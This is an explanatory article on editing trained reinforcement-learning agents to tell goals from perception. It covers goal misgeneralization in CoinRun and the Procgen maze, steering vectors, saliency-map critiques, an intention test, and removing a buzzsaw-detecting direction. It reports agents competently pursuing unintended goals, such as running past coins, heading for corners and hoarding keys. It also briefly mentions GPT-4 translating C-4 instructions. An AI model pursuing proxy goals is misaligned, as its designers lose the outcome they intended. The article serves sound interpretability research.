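# Editing trained reinforcement-learning agents to explain their behaviour: goals, perception and how to tell them apart

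## Trained agents and the places where they can be edited

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by acting in an environment, such as a video game or a simulated room, and collecting a numerical score called the reward. At each step the agent receives an observation and picks an action, then the environment changes and may give a reward. One attempt from start to finish is called an episode. In most current systems a neural network chooses the actions, and nobody can tell why by reading the millions of numbers inside it. Researchers therefore change something in the agent's surroundings or inside the network and watch what the agent does next. They often describe the result as blinding the agent to an object or changing its goal, but it can be hard to tell which has happened.

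### From an image to an action

One much-studied agent steers a mouse through a maze towards a piece of cheese. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained the agent in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, and Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) examined its internal workings in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*. The agent observes a 64 by 64 pixel colour image, which passes through 15 convolutional layers. A convolutional layer slides small grids of learned numbers, called filters, across its input, multiplying and adding at every position. Each filter produces one grid of results, called a channel, whose positions correspond roughly to places in the image.

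The maze network's weights are the about 3.5 million numbers it learns during training, which stay fixed once training ends. Its activations are the values it computes afresh for every image. About halfway through the network, there are 128 channels of 16 by 16 positions each, or 32,768 activations.

The last layers produce two outputs. One is the policy: a score for each of five actions (up, down, left, right, do nothing), which the softmax function turns into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing by the sum. The program draws the next move from these probabilities. The other output is the value function, an estimate of the future discounted reward from the present situation:

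V = expected value of (r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …)

Here r₁ is the reward at the next step, r₂ is the reward at the step after that, and γ is a discount factor, which Langosco and colleagues set to 0.999. A reward 50 steps further off then counts for about 95 percent of its size, and one 500 steps further off for about 61 percent. Both outputs depend on the same convolutional layers, so an edit halfway through the network can alter both. The agent has no memory, so whatever it computes about the maze comes from the current image and the weights.

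### What the reward leaves open

During training, the agent plays and an algorithm (Proximal Policy Optimization, in this case) adjusts the network's weights. Actions that led to more reward than the value function predicted become more probable in similar situations, and actions that led to less become less probable. The reward is never an input to the network and affects the weights only through the episodes that occurred. If the cheese lay in the top-right corner of every training maze, a computation that heads for the cheese and one that heads for the corner would have earned the same reward. Knowing the reward function is therefore not enough to determine what the trained network pursues.

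In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) measured how much the training reward leaves undetermined about an agent's goal. They trained each of 108 agents to reach an object of a particular colour and shape in small mazes, then trained most of them to reach a second such object. The agents never had to choose between objects during training. Brown and Young then tested every agent in mazes with two objects, covering all 276 pairs of 24 objects, with 100 episodes per pair. For each agent, they fitted a single score to each object and used the difference between two scores to predict which object the agent would reach more often. The predictions were correct for 89.7 percent of the pairs held out from the fitting.

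So the agents had orderly preferences that the reward had not specified. Shape guided them more than colour did, and preferences from the first stage of training persisted through the second. But the scores summarise choices, and a choice can have more than one cause. Black carried over least of all the features. Black shapes could score low because the agent's network barely responds to them, or because the agent registers them perfectly well and goes elsewhere.

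### CoinRun and the maze

Most of the editing experiments use one of two games. One is CoinRun, a side-view platform game introduced in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018). The character starts at the far left and must get past stationary and moving obstacles, which kill it on contact, to reach a single coin at the far right. The only reward is a fixed amount for collecting the coin. A level ends when the character collects the coin or dies, or after 1,000 steps; good play takes between 50 and 500. Because the image stays centred on the character, the coin comes into view only near the end, and a successful agent spends most of a level running right with no coin in sight.

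The maze comes from Procgen, a suite of 16 games that Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019) presented in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*. A mouse moves up, down, left or right through a maze of between 3 by 3 and 25 by 25 squares to find a single piece of cheese. In the version that Mini and colleagues mainly studied, reaching the cheese gives a reward of 10 and ends the episode, and during training the cheese was always somewhere in the 5-by-5 region at the top right. The mazes contain no loops, so there is exactly one shortest path between any two squares. In many mazes, the mouse's paths to the cheese and to the top-right corner start out the same and then split at a square called the decision square. The agent's move there shows whether it is heading for the cheese or the corner.

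In both games a program generates each level at random, which keeps an agent from relying on memorised routes. When Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues trained one type of network on only 100 CoinRun levels, it solved 99 percent of those levels but only 67 percent of new ones. With 16,000 training levels, it solved 98 percent of new ones. An agent trained on only 100 levels would be a poor subject for these experiments, because its moves may depend on incidental details of familiar levels instead of on coins and obstacles.

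### Four places to intervene

The world comes first in the chain from game to action. A researcher who moves the cheese changes the game itself, so the mouse collects its reward at the new place and the episode ends there.

The second place to edit is the image, where the researcher repaints pixels without changing the game. For example, the original CoinRun paints the character's horizontal and vertical speed into two small squares at the top left of each image. Repainting a square gives the network a false speed without changing the character's actual speed. For an agent without memory, moving the cheese in the game and repainting the image to match have the same effect for a single step, because the same pixels produce the same action probabilities. The effects differ later, for instance when the mouse reaches a painted cheese and nothing happens.

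The third kind of edit changes the activations, which are the network's intermediate results. The researcher lets the network start processing an image, overwrites some of these results, and lets it finish. The edit lasts only as long as the researcher keeps applying it. The fourth kind changes the weights, so it is permanent and affects every later image. In practice, these two kinds overlap. Setting to zero every weight through which later layers read a channel affects those layers in the same way as setting the channel to zero at every step. Mini and colleagues also point out that adding the same numbers to the activations each time amounts to giving the network a new bias term, a constant that a layer adds to its results.

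Three operations on activations recur throughout this research, and a toy network with two activations can illustrate them. The two activations are also the network's scores for two moves, right (towards the cheese) and up (towards the corner). In maze A the activations are (3, 1), so the softmax function gives "right" a probability of e³/(e³ + e¹), or about 0.88.

Ablation removes a component's contribution, usually by setting it to zero. Ablating the first activation gives (0, 1), and the probability of "right" falls to 0.27. However, the network may never produce a zero there in ordinary play, in which case part of the change in behaviour may come from later layers receiving a value unlike any in training.

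Resampling replaces some activations with those the same network computed on a different input. Suppose maze B, which has its cheese somewhere else, gives (0.5, 2). Copying only the first number into the run on maze A makes (0.5, 1), and "right" drops to 0.38. Suppose maze C, which has different walls but its cheese in the same place as A, gives (3, 0.2). Copying its first number into the run on maze A changes nothing. These results suggest that this activation depends on where the cheese is and hardly at all on the walls.

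A steering vector is a fixed set of numbers that the researcher adds to or subtracts from a network's activations. It is usually the difference between the activations from two runs. If the activations in maze A are (3, 1) with cheese and (0.5, 1.5) without, the vector is (2.5, −0.5). Subtracting it at a later step with activations of (4, 1) leaves (1.5, 1.5), which makes the moves equally likely. Subtracting it at the original step with cheese gives (0.5, 1.5), the same activations as in the maze without cheese, so the rest of the network computes the same output as if the cheese had been removed.

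### Perception, belief, goal, plan and capability

Explanations of these edits use everyday psychological words such as "goal" and "perception", which can name roles in a computation without implying that the agent experiences anything. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, illustrates this with a thermostat that represents the temperature as 60 degrees and aims for 70. The first state describes the room and the second selects an outcome. The same content can fill either role. For example, a system may represent an earthquake as something that has happened or as something to bring about. Behaviour alone may not show which state has changed, since the thermostat turns the heating off whether someone warms its sensor to 75 degrees or turns its dial down to 55.

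Perception here is the part of the computation that registers what is around the agent and where. A belief is a state that represents how things are and that the agent relies on to choose actions, whether or not the current image supports it. Chalmers places active states of this kind in a network's activations and standing ones in its weights, so an agent without memory could still have a standing belief, such as that cheese is at the top right. A plan is a state that represents several steps ahead and guides later actions. Altering it should change the agent's route but not its destination. Capability is what the agent can bring about once something selects the outcome, such as finding a way through a maze or timing a jump over a saw.

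"Goal" can mean either the outcome that a policy brings about across varied circumstances, which an observer infers from behaviour, or an internal state that selects that outcome. The two senses are easy to confuse. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) uses the second, describing a goal as a mental state that orients behaviour towards whatever is likely to achieve it.

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) find problems with identifying goals either from behaviour or from a network's internals. They examine a behavioural definition by MacDermott and colleagues, under which a mouse has cheese as its goal to the extent that the hypothesis "it is optimising for cheese" predicts its moves. If there is no cheese in the maze, every path is equally good, so aimless wandering fits the hypothesis as well as anything else. If the mouse is replaced with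 a stone, the definition has to separate lacking a goal from lacking the means to reach it. Looking inside the network is also difficult, because two networks may implement the same pursuit in quite different ways, and a mouse that reliably finds cheese may internally track only something yellow.

They also trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two tasks, and tested whether a separate classifier could tell from the raw weights which task a network had learned. It did no better than chance. This is weak evidence against internal goals, because raw weights are an unpromising place to look for them.

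Activations are a better place to edit. Mini and colleagues found 11 of the 128 channels in the middle of the maze network whose activity tracks the cheese's position, and they call these channels goal representations. But a channel that tracks the cheese could just as well be part of perception. Whether it represents a goal depends on how the rest of the network uses it.

Information inside a network may also have no visible effect on its actions. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes resampling in GPT-OSS-20B, a language model navigating a grid, where activations were replaced with ones from runs in which the goal or the agent was somewhere else. Replacing them one layer at a time changed the model's action in none of 456 runs. Perhaps those activations did not affect the choice, or perhaps other layers still carried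 the original position. In a control where the action should stay the same, it did so in all 144 runs, but this adds little evidence because the edits did not change the action in any of the other runs either.

### Competent pursuit of the wrong thing

Goal misgeneralization occurs when an agent competently pursues an unintended goal in situations unlike those it was trained in. Langosco and colleagues call the reward that the agent was trained on the intended objective, and the one it appears to optimise afterwards the behavioural objective. The two can differ even when the designers chose the right reward. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) distinguishes this from goal misspecification, in which the designers reward the wrong thing. CoinRun, for example, rewards an agent only for getting the coin, but the agent can still learn a tendency to run to the end of the level.

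The word "competent" needs a test, since an agent that blunders about also scores badly. The formal definition of Langosco and colleagues compares two explanations of the agent's path, τ. One averages over possible reward functions R that an agent might be pursuing, and the other over fixed rules d that map what is in front of the agent to a move:

p_agent(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) η(R)  and  p_device(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) η(d)

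The η terms are the prior weights of each reward function and each rule. Goal misgeneralization occurs when the reward is low and, on average, the first probability exceeds the second. Langosco and colleagues tested this on scripted paths in a 20-by-20 grid. They scored each fit by its negative log probability, so lower is better. Paths that led efficiently to the goal's old location scored 14.1 when modelled as pursuing a goal and 30 when modelled as following a fixed rule. Paths that mostly wandered scored 72 and 69, so the fixed rule fit slightly better. The calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments.

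*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) uses a rougher check, measuring whether a low-scoring agent still does well on levels where the intended and unintended goals coincide, and whether it achieves the unintended goal on levels where they differ. If it does both, incapacity is a poor explanation for its low score.

Both tests measure only the agent's behaviour. When Langosco and colleagues moved the coin, their CoinRun agent generally ran past it to the end of the level, dodging obstacles as skilfully as before. They introduce the case by suggesting that such an agent "might not recognize the coin when it is positioned elsewhere", which concerns perception, but the term they adopt for it concerns goals. An agent that never registers the moved coin will run past it, and so will one that registers the coin but does not pursue it, so this behaviour alone does not show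 which kind of agent the training produced.

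## Changing the surroundings to see what an agent pursues

In CoinRun levels with the coin at the far right, an agent heading for the coin makes the same moves as one heading right. If a researcher puts the coin somewhere else, the two goals lead to different moves, and the agent's path shows which one it follows. The same method works for any two features that always occur together in training. The researcher builds a situation where they occur separately, keeps everything else as similar as possible, and sees which one the agent's choices track.

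*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* gives a formal definition of the levels that make such a test possible. Let R be the intended reward function, R′ an unintended one (a proxy), and V the expected return of a policy π in a level θ. A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the intended reward:

argmax V(π; R′, θ) ⊆ argmax V(π; R, θ)

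Here "argmax" is the set of policies with the highest expected return. In a distinguishing level, at least one policy that is optimal for the proxy is suboptimal for the intended reward.

The definition helps explain why a few counterexamples in training may not stop an agent from learning to pursue a proxy. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, and 1 percent of the training levels are distinguishing. An agent that pursues the proxy everywhere loses at most 0.01 in average return, so training that stops within 0.01 of the best possible score can produce that agent. In small grid mazes, ordinary training produced agents that went to the corner instead of the cheese until about 10 percent of the levels were distinguishing. When the proxy was a dish that usually shared a square with the cheese, about 1 percent was enough to prevent agents from pursuing the proxy.

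The result of a test can also depend on where the target is placed. The same researchers built 122 copies of one maze, with identical walls and starting point, and put the cheese on a different square in each. Agents trained on a larger share of distinguishing levels reached the cheese in more of these positions. Some agents therefore appeared to seek the cheese in one copy of the maze and the corner in another.

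### Moving the coin and the cheese

In the main CoinRun experiment of Langosco and colleagues, the test levels had the coin at a random reachable place instead of next to the end wall. An agent that ignores coins will still hit some by accident, so the researchers worked out how often a policy would miss a coin it could not see. Even agents trained only with coins at the end of a level missed the moved coin less often than this baseline, so the coin had some effect on them. This counts against the simplest perceptual explanation, that the network does not respond at all to a coin in an unfamiliar place.

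Placing the coin at a random location in just 2 percent of training levels made the agents much more likely to collect it in the test. This result fits both explanations, because those levels may have taught the network either to detect coins in new places or to head for coins it already detected.

The agent might also have been heading for the tall wall behind the coin instead of just moving right. To test this, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it passed through and kept going right. The value function followed a different feature. In a typical episode, its estimate peaked when the character stood just left of the wall, and across 950 images, the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to the estimate at any stage of a level. Since the policy and the value function share layers, the network evidently represents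 something about the end of the level, even though the policy does not stop there.

A maze agent trained with the cheese always in the top-right corner still went there when the cheese was elsewhere. Langosco and colleagues then trained other agents with the cheese placed anywhere in a top-right region, varying the region's size from 1 to 16. Larger regions made the agents more likely to reach cheese in other parts of the maze, but the agents still used location as a proxy for the cheese until the region was quite large.

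Another experiment changed how common two objects were. The agent collected keys and used them up opening chests, and only opening a chest earned a reward. Training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, and test mazes had twice as many keys as chests. In the test, the agent went out of its way to gather every key before opening the last chest, though it could use only half of them. Occasionally it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the key icons in the corner of the screen, which only show what it has already collected. The agent seems to have two faults: it pursues keys for their own sake, and it responds to a picture of a key as if it were a key in the maze.

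### Telling a wrong goal from lost competence

An agent may also do badly in new surroundings because it no longer plays well, rather than because it pursues the wrong goal. Langosco and colleagues distinguish the two with the "agents and devices" measure, which compares how well goal pursuit and rule-following explain an agent's paths. In their grid, paths that reached the goal wherever it lay scored 10.5 as goal pursuit and 30.5 as rule-following, where a lower score means a better fit. The measure gave these paths a 0.9999 probability of coming from a goal-pursuing agent. It gave the same probability to paths that led efficiently to the goal's old location, and 0.07 to paths that mostly wandered.

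The measure therefore detects competent pursuit, whether the goal is right or wrong. Identifying the goal takes a further step:

η(R | τ) ∝ p(τ | R) η(R)

Each candidate reward function R puts the reward on a different square. Once the agent has taken a path τ, the weight of R is proportional to its prior weight, η(R), multiplied by the probability that an agent pursuing R would take that path. An efficient path to the old location therefore raises the weight of the candidate that puts the reward there.

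A useful list of candidates and prior weights is generally hard to draw up. Another gap, which *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out, is that Langosco and colleagues formally define goal-directedness but not how low a reward must be to count as low. In CoinRun, they simply counted failures. They recorded a capability failure when the agent died or got stuck in the training environment, and goal misgeneralization when it missed the coin but reached the end of a test level.

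### Predicting which way the mouse will turn

Mini and colleagues asked which features of a maze predict whether a maze agent goes to the cheese or towards the corner. They ran the agent in 10,000 random mazes and kept the 5,239 that had a decision square and had the cheese outside the training region. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4 percent of these mazes.

They then used logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of features into a probability. If p is the probability that the agent reaches the cheese, their final equation was:

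log(p / (1 − p)) = 1.355 − 1.405A − 0.577B − 0.516C

A is the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top-right square. B is the number of steps along the path from the decision square to the cheese, and C is the straight-line distance between those two points. All three weights are negative, so the agent was less likely to reach the cheese when any of these distances was larger. The equation correctly predicted 82.4 percent of outcomes in mazes not used to fit it, making over a third fewer errors than the baseline.

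Feature C is surprising because the mouse cannot walk through walls, so an agent that maximised its discounted reward would generally respond to the number of steps and not to straight-line distance. Mini and colleagues conclude that visual closeness to the cheese triggers the agent's pursuit of it. But the regression cannot show whether nearby cheese produces a stronger response in the layers that detect it, or whether the network detects near and distant cheese equally well and gives near cheese more influence over the choice.

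There is also a statistical difficulty. B and C have a correlation of 0.886, because squares that are close together usually have a short path between them. When features overlap this much, which statisticians call collinearity, a regression can divide the credit between them almost arbitrarily, and even the sign of a weight may mislead. Mini and colleagues had started with 11 features, six of which beat the baseline on their own. They measured the overlap among the six with the variance inflation factor:

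VIF = 1 / (1 − R²)

R² is the share of one feature's variation that the other features account for. A variance inflation factor above 4 is a warning sign, and the factors here ranged from about 5 to 108. At 108, the other five features account for 99 percent of the variation.

The researchers responded by looking for features whose weights kept the same sign however they ran the analysis. They refitted the six-feature regression on 2,000 random splits of the data, and only A, B and C never changed sign. The signs of these three also held in regressions on 200 random subsets of the features, and a second set of 10,000 mazes supported the same conclusions. They then dropped each of the three in turn:

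| Features used | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| None (always predict cheese) | 71.4% |
| All six | 84.1% |
| A, B and C | 82.4% |
| B and C | 75.9% |
| A and C (no path length) | 81.9% |
| A and B (no straight-line distance to the cheese) | 81.7% |

Dropping B or C makes little difference because each can largely substitute for the other. Path length has better support because Mini and colleagues also compared two mazes in which they lengthened the path while holding the straight-line distances constant, and the agent became far less likely to turn towards the cheese. Mini and colleagues are more cautious about straight-line distance. Across 13 networks with different training regions for the cheese, the weight for path length was always negative, while the weight for straight-line distance to the cheese was negative in nine, zero in three and positive in one.

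### Colour, shape and what reaches the network

Langosco and colleagues also tested whether an agent pursued an object's colour or its shape. They trained the agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then placed it in mazes with a red line and a yellow gem. It went to the gem in 89 percent of 102 runs, excluding cases where the red line blocked the way to the gem. The agent appeared to have learned to pursue colour rather than shape.

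In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) found that shrinking the images made lines vanish about half the time but gems only about 20 percent of the time. The program shrinks each image from 512 by 512 pixels to 64 by 64 before the network receives it. An agent cannot head for a line missing from its image, so some of the apparent preference for yellow could have come from the shrinking.

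They therefore built a simpler version with 5-by-5 mazes, no dead ends, and objects that stayed visible in the small image. This cut the training time for one agent from 40 hours to 40 minutes. They trained over 1,000 agents and tested them in more than 10 million episodes. In each main experiment, 100 agents differed only in their random seed, which sets a network's initial weights and its training levels. Each agent played the same 1,000 test levels.

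Ramanauskas and Şimşek measured competence by episode length. Trained agents took about 4 steps to reach a target, and random ones took 96. They also used an invisible object to test how often an agent heading for one object steps on another by chance. This happened about 20 percent of the time, so they counted choosing an object 80 percent of the time as a full preference for it.

In tests, most agents trained on a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line, as in the original experiment. But when the line was green, many of them chose the line. Those agents seemed to prefer shape to colour, although their training differed from that of the others only in the random seed.

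Ramanauskas and Şimşek propose an explanation based on how computers store colour. An image reaches the network as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. Yellow has high values in the red and green grids and none in the blue. An agent can therefore learn to find a yellow line using the red grid, the green grid or both, and earn the same reward. If it relies on the green grid, a green line looks the same to it as the yellow line from training, and a red line on a black background is invisible. If it relies on the red grid, the green line is invisible instead.

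If this account is right, an agent that favours a green line over a red one should also favour a yellow gem over a red line, because it barely registers the red line in either case. Ramanauskas and Şimşek tested this with 100 new agents trained on black backgrounds. The first preference accounted for 56 percent of the variation in the second (an R² of 0.56). The apparent choice between shape and colour therefore depended a good deal on perception, meaning here which numbers in the image the network uses to detect its target. But perception was not the only influence. One agent favoured the green line over the red line and the red line over the yellow gem, so it may have learned to respond to shape.

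Any conclusion drawn from a single trained network may not hold for another trained by the same procedure with a different seed. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained another 512 agents to reach a white line and found some that behaved like none of the others. For example, only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable.

### Why heat maps need an intervention behind them

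A saliency map is a heat map showing which parts of an image most affect a network's output. One common method blurs a small patch, measures how much the output changes, and repeats this across the image. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, examined 46 claims that researchers had based on such maps of game-playing agents. In 40 of them, the researchers used the map to propose an explanation of what an agent had learned, but they gave further experimental evidence for only three claims.

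Atrey and colleagues tested three such explanations by changing the game. In Breakout, a player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks, and a gap in the bricks lets the ball reach the top rows. Saliency maps are bright around this gap, which suggests that the agent has learned to aim at it. If so, the bright region should follow the gap when the bricks shift sideways. But the brightness around the gap depended on where the gap was, and mirroring the bricks, ball and paddle together did not restore the original pattern.

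In Amidar, a maze game with enemies, the displayed score was often as salient as the player's own character. The researchers froze the score, made it count down, reset it at intervals or replaced it with random numbers. These changes reduced the reward by different amounts, usually because the agent died early, yet the saliency of the score hardly changed. The agent's play therefore depended on the score, but almost nothing about how could be learned from the saliency map. Measurements over 1,000 frames also showed no meaningful relation between an enemy's saliency and its distance from the player, although enemies had seemed to become more salient as they approached. Moving them nearer or further away had almost no effect on their saliency.

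Atrey and colleagues also warn about "fat-hand" interventions, which change other relevant things along with the one under study. Moving the cheese in a maze can easily be one, because it may change the path length, the straight-line distance and the distance from the corner together. Mini and colleagues partly avoid this problem by comparing two mazes with matched straight-line distances.

### Altered Atari games

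Recent work has combined saliency maps with altered games more often. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares the attention profiles of agents trained with four algorithms with how well those agents cope with changes to Breakout. It tests 10 agents per algorithm after every million training steps. In *Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), saliency maps suggest that a Pong agent constantly attends to the scoreboard and the opponent's paddle. Neither is necessary for winning, and the researchers cover such areas in their altered games.

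In Pong, the computer opponent moves its paddle up or down to follow the ball, so the paddle's height is a good guide to the ball's height. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier findings that agents rely on this cue and play worse when the opponent is hidden or behaves differently. Saliency maps had highlighted the ball and both paddles, which made it look as though the agents were following the ball. Such an agent may still have the intended goal, in the sense of the outcome it brings about in ordinary play. The fault is in how it works out where the ball is. A lower score in an altered game is therefore not enough to show that an agent pursues a different goal.

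Blüml and colleagues made more than 224 variations of over 33 Atari games by overwriting values in the games' memory. In one version of Pong, the opponent freezes whenever the ball is travelling towards the agent. Most variations make a game easier, because an agent that does worse in a harder game may do so only because of the added difficulty. In Freeway, where the player guides a chicken across a busy road, one variation stops all the cars.

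A test with about 130 people on 15 games checked whether the changes did make the games easier. Each person practised the original game, then played both versions. Human scores were higher on the changed versions of 13 games and lower on the other two. The agents mostly did worse on the changed versions. One of the strongest types, IMPALA, lost more than half of its performance on 10 of the 15 games, and the other standard types that learn from pixels lost even more.

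Blüml and colleagues take these losses as evidence that agents learn shortcuts. But some of the losses may come from unfamiliar input, because a change that makes a game easier for people can still produce images unlike any in the network's training. Blüml and colleagues also tested object-based agents, which receive a list of objects with properties such as position and size instead of raw pixels. Colour changes had very little effect on these agents, but their performance still fell considerably when the rules or movements in a game changed, which a failure to recognise the objects cannot explain.

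### A test for intention

Rajcic and Søgaard argue that what it means for an agent to intend to eat cheese is open to negotiation. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) offers a definition that an experiment can test. Informally, an agent intends to cause an outcome if it would lose its reason for acting if the outcome were guaranteed anyway. For example, Alice waters her plants so that they will grow. She would stop if they were guaranteed to grow without water, so she intends the growth. If her watering also wets the path, that is a side effect, because she would keep watering even if the path were guaranteed to get wet anyway.

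The behavioural version compares what an agent does before and after the researcher fixes an outcome. Let M be a causal model of the environment, O the outcome and Γ(M) the policy that the agent adopts in M. In its simplest form, the test for intending O is:

Γ(M) ≠ Γ(M with O guaranteed)

An agent may act for several reasons together, so the full definition uses the smallest set of outcomes that changes the agent's policy when the researcher guarantees them all. The researcher guarantees them only in circumstances where the agent's action makes a difference.

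Ward and colleagues applied the test to the CoinRun results. The agent trained only with coins at the end of the level continued to the end even when the coin was directly in front of it. They concluded that it did not intend to get the coin, or at least that the coin was not a sufficient reason for its behaviour. They could not check every combination of outcomes. An agent trained with coins in many places changed its behaviour when the coin was in front of it, so by this test it intended to get the coin.

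They also prove, under strong assumptions, that the behavioural test agrees with a definition based on the agent's own beliefs and utilities. The agent has to choose an optimal policy after every possible intervention and switch policies only when the new one is strictly better. In practice, the observer and agent must also share a causal model of the environment, and the observer must be able to make enough interventions.

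These conditions do not hold for an agent that fails to register a moved coin. Guaranteeing the coin does not change its behaviour, so the test returns "not intended" whether the agent is indifferent to coins or cannot detect this one. The verdict on the first CoinRun agent therefore depends on assuming that its perception was intact.

The intervention may also change more than the outcome it is meant to hold fixed. Ward and colleagues describe a conversation in which OpenAI's language model GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. A likely explanation is that the added sentence drew the model's attention to what the text was about. Applied naively, the test would instead lead to the less likely conclusion that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives.

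### What an agent's path leaves open

In principle, experiments on behaviour can identify an agent's goal. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* lists what this requires: full observability, an agent that maximises its utility optimally and generalises perfectly to new environments, and an observer who is free to design those environments. The agents in these experiments are interesting precisely because they do not generalise perfectly. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) assume only that an internal model of the world guides the agent. They derive bounds on how it will act in new environments, which set a theoretical limit on what anyone can predict from behaviour alone.

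Even perfectly predicting an agent's actions would not reveal everything about its network. Imagine two CoinRun networks that choose the same action for every possible image. In one, a group of activations responds reliably to a coin in an unfamiliar place, but the later layers don't use it to choose a move. The other has no such activations. Moving, hiding or adding coins can't distinguish the networks, because both will choose the same action for any resulting image. Finding the difference requires access to their activations or weights. Researchers have used such access to make a CoinRun agent act as though buzzsaws were invisible and to find the channels that track the cheese in the maze network.

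## Blinding an agent to one kind of object

In *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) edited the weights of a CoinRun agent so that it ran into buzzsaws far more often. They were testing their claim that a small part of the network detects buzzsaws. If it does, removing that part should make buzzsaws kill the agent more often but leave its other skills intact. The method began with this experiment, and later researchers have reused its tools and network design.

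The network has five convolutional layers followed by three fully connected ones, in which every number depends on every number in the layer before. Hilton and colleagues adapted it from a design with 12 convolutional layers. Having fewer layers seemed to gather the object detectors into the third layer instead of spreading them over several. The researchers also removed the residual connections, which let information skip past a layer, so everything the later layers receive about the image passes through the third. After about 2 billion training steps, the agent failed about one level in 200.

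### Finding a direction for each object

The third layer has 32 channels, which aren't labelled by what they respond to. To find the ones that respond to buzzsaws, Hilton and colleagues began with the value function. Only the coin earns a reward in CoinRun, so this function effectively estimates the probability that the agent will finish the level, discounted for time. They then used attribution to measure how much each activation in the third layer raises or lowers this estimate.

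An invented example shows why attribution takes some care. Suppose the rest of the network computes the value from two activations, a₁ for coins and a₂ for buzzsaws:

F(a₁, a₂) = 0.5 + 0.3 × min(a₁, 1) − 0.2 × a₂

If the activations are (2, 1), the value is 0.6. A simple method multiplies each activation by its gradient, the rate at which the value changes as that activation rises. But raising the coin activation above 1 has no effect on the value, so its gradient at 2 is zero, and the method gives the coin no credit for the 0.3 it added.

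Hilton and colleagues instead used integrated gradients:

attribution = A(x) ⊙ ∫₀¹ ∇F(αA(x)) dα

Here A(x) is the list of activations for image x, F is the part of the network that turns them into a value, ∇F is the list of gradients, and ⊙ means multiplying two lists entry by entry. As α goes from 0 to 1, the activations rise together from zero to their actual size, and the integral averages the gradients along the way. The researchers approximated this integral by averaging the gradients at ten evenly spaced values of α.

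In the example, the coin activation's gradient is 0.3 over the first half of the path and zero over the second, so it averages 0.15. Multiplying this average by the activation of 2 gives an attribution of 0.3. The buzzsaw activation has an attribution of −0.2. The two attributions sum to 0.1, which is exactly the difference between the value for this image and the value when both activations are zero.

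A single image produces thousands of attributions, so the next step was to look for patterns that recur. The researchers computed attributions for a few thousand images and arranged them in a table, M, with one row for each position in each image and one column for each of the 32 channels. They then applied non-negative matrix factorization, which approximates a table as the product of two smaller ones that contain no negative numbers:

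M ≈ WH

Each row of H is a direction, a fixed mixture of the 32 channels. W records how strongly each direction appears at each position. Attributions can be negative, so the researchers put the positive and negative parts in separate rows and dropped the minus signs. A row of (0.3, −0.2) would become (0.3, 0) and (0, 0.2). Most of the directions were close to a single channel.

They also tried factorizing the activations themselves. Using attributions worked better when they wanted only a few directions, because it favours channels that influence the value estimate over channels that merely respond to something.

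To label a direction, the researchers collected the image patches where it was strongest and looked at what they had in common. The labels included "buzzsaw obstacle", "coin", "enemy moving left" and "agent or enemy moving right". They also tried generating an image that activated each direction as strongly as possible. This method works well for networks that classify photographs, but for this layer it produced only featureless clouds of colour.

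The labels are approximate. For example, the coin direction also responds strongly to the small square at the top left of the image when that square is white, which happens when the character is moving right at full speed. Coins never appear in the left half of the image, so later layers could use position to distinguish the square from a coin.

The attributions can also mislead. In one image, the buzzsaw channel had positive attribution at one position and negative attribution right beside it. Hilton and colleagues suspect the cause is collinearity, which also made the maze regressions hard to interpret. If the value should rise by 2 percentage points when the end of the level comes into view, the network could add 1 point each for the coin and the long wall beside it, or add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall. Attribution could therefore suggest which direction to edit, but the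 researchers had to edit it to find out what the agent used it for.

### Removing the buzzsaw direction

Let v be the direction to remove, written as a list of 32 numbers. The edit uses the projection matrix

P = I − vvᵀ/‖v‖²

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves any list unchanged, and ‖v‖² is the sum of the squares of v's entries. Multiplying a list of activations by P subtracts the part that lies along v and keeps the rest.

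With three channels the arithmetic is short. Let v = (1, 3, 0), so ‖v‖² = 10, and let the activations at one position be a = (2, 4, 5). Multiplying a and v entry by entry and adding up gives 2 + 12 + 0 = 14. The part of a along v is therefore 14/10 of v, or (1.4, 4.2, 0), and subtracting it leaves

Pa = (0.6, −0.2, 5)

The third channel plays no part in v, so it keeps its full value.

Hilton and colleagues made this change in the weights. Suppose a filter in the next layer reads the three channels with weights w = (1, 2, 1). Before the edit, its result is 2 + 8 + 5 = 15. The edit replaces w with Pw = (0.3, −0.1, 1), which changes the result to 0.6 − 0.4 + 5 = 5.2. If the buzzsaw signal then grows by 2v, the activations become (4, 10, 5). The original filter's result rises from 15 to 29, while the edited filter's result stays at 5.2, as it would if any other multiple of v were added.

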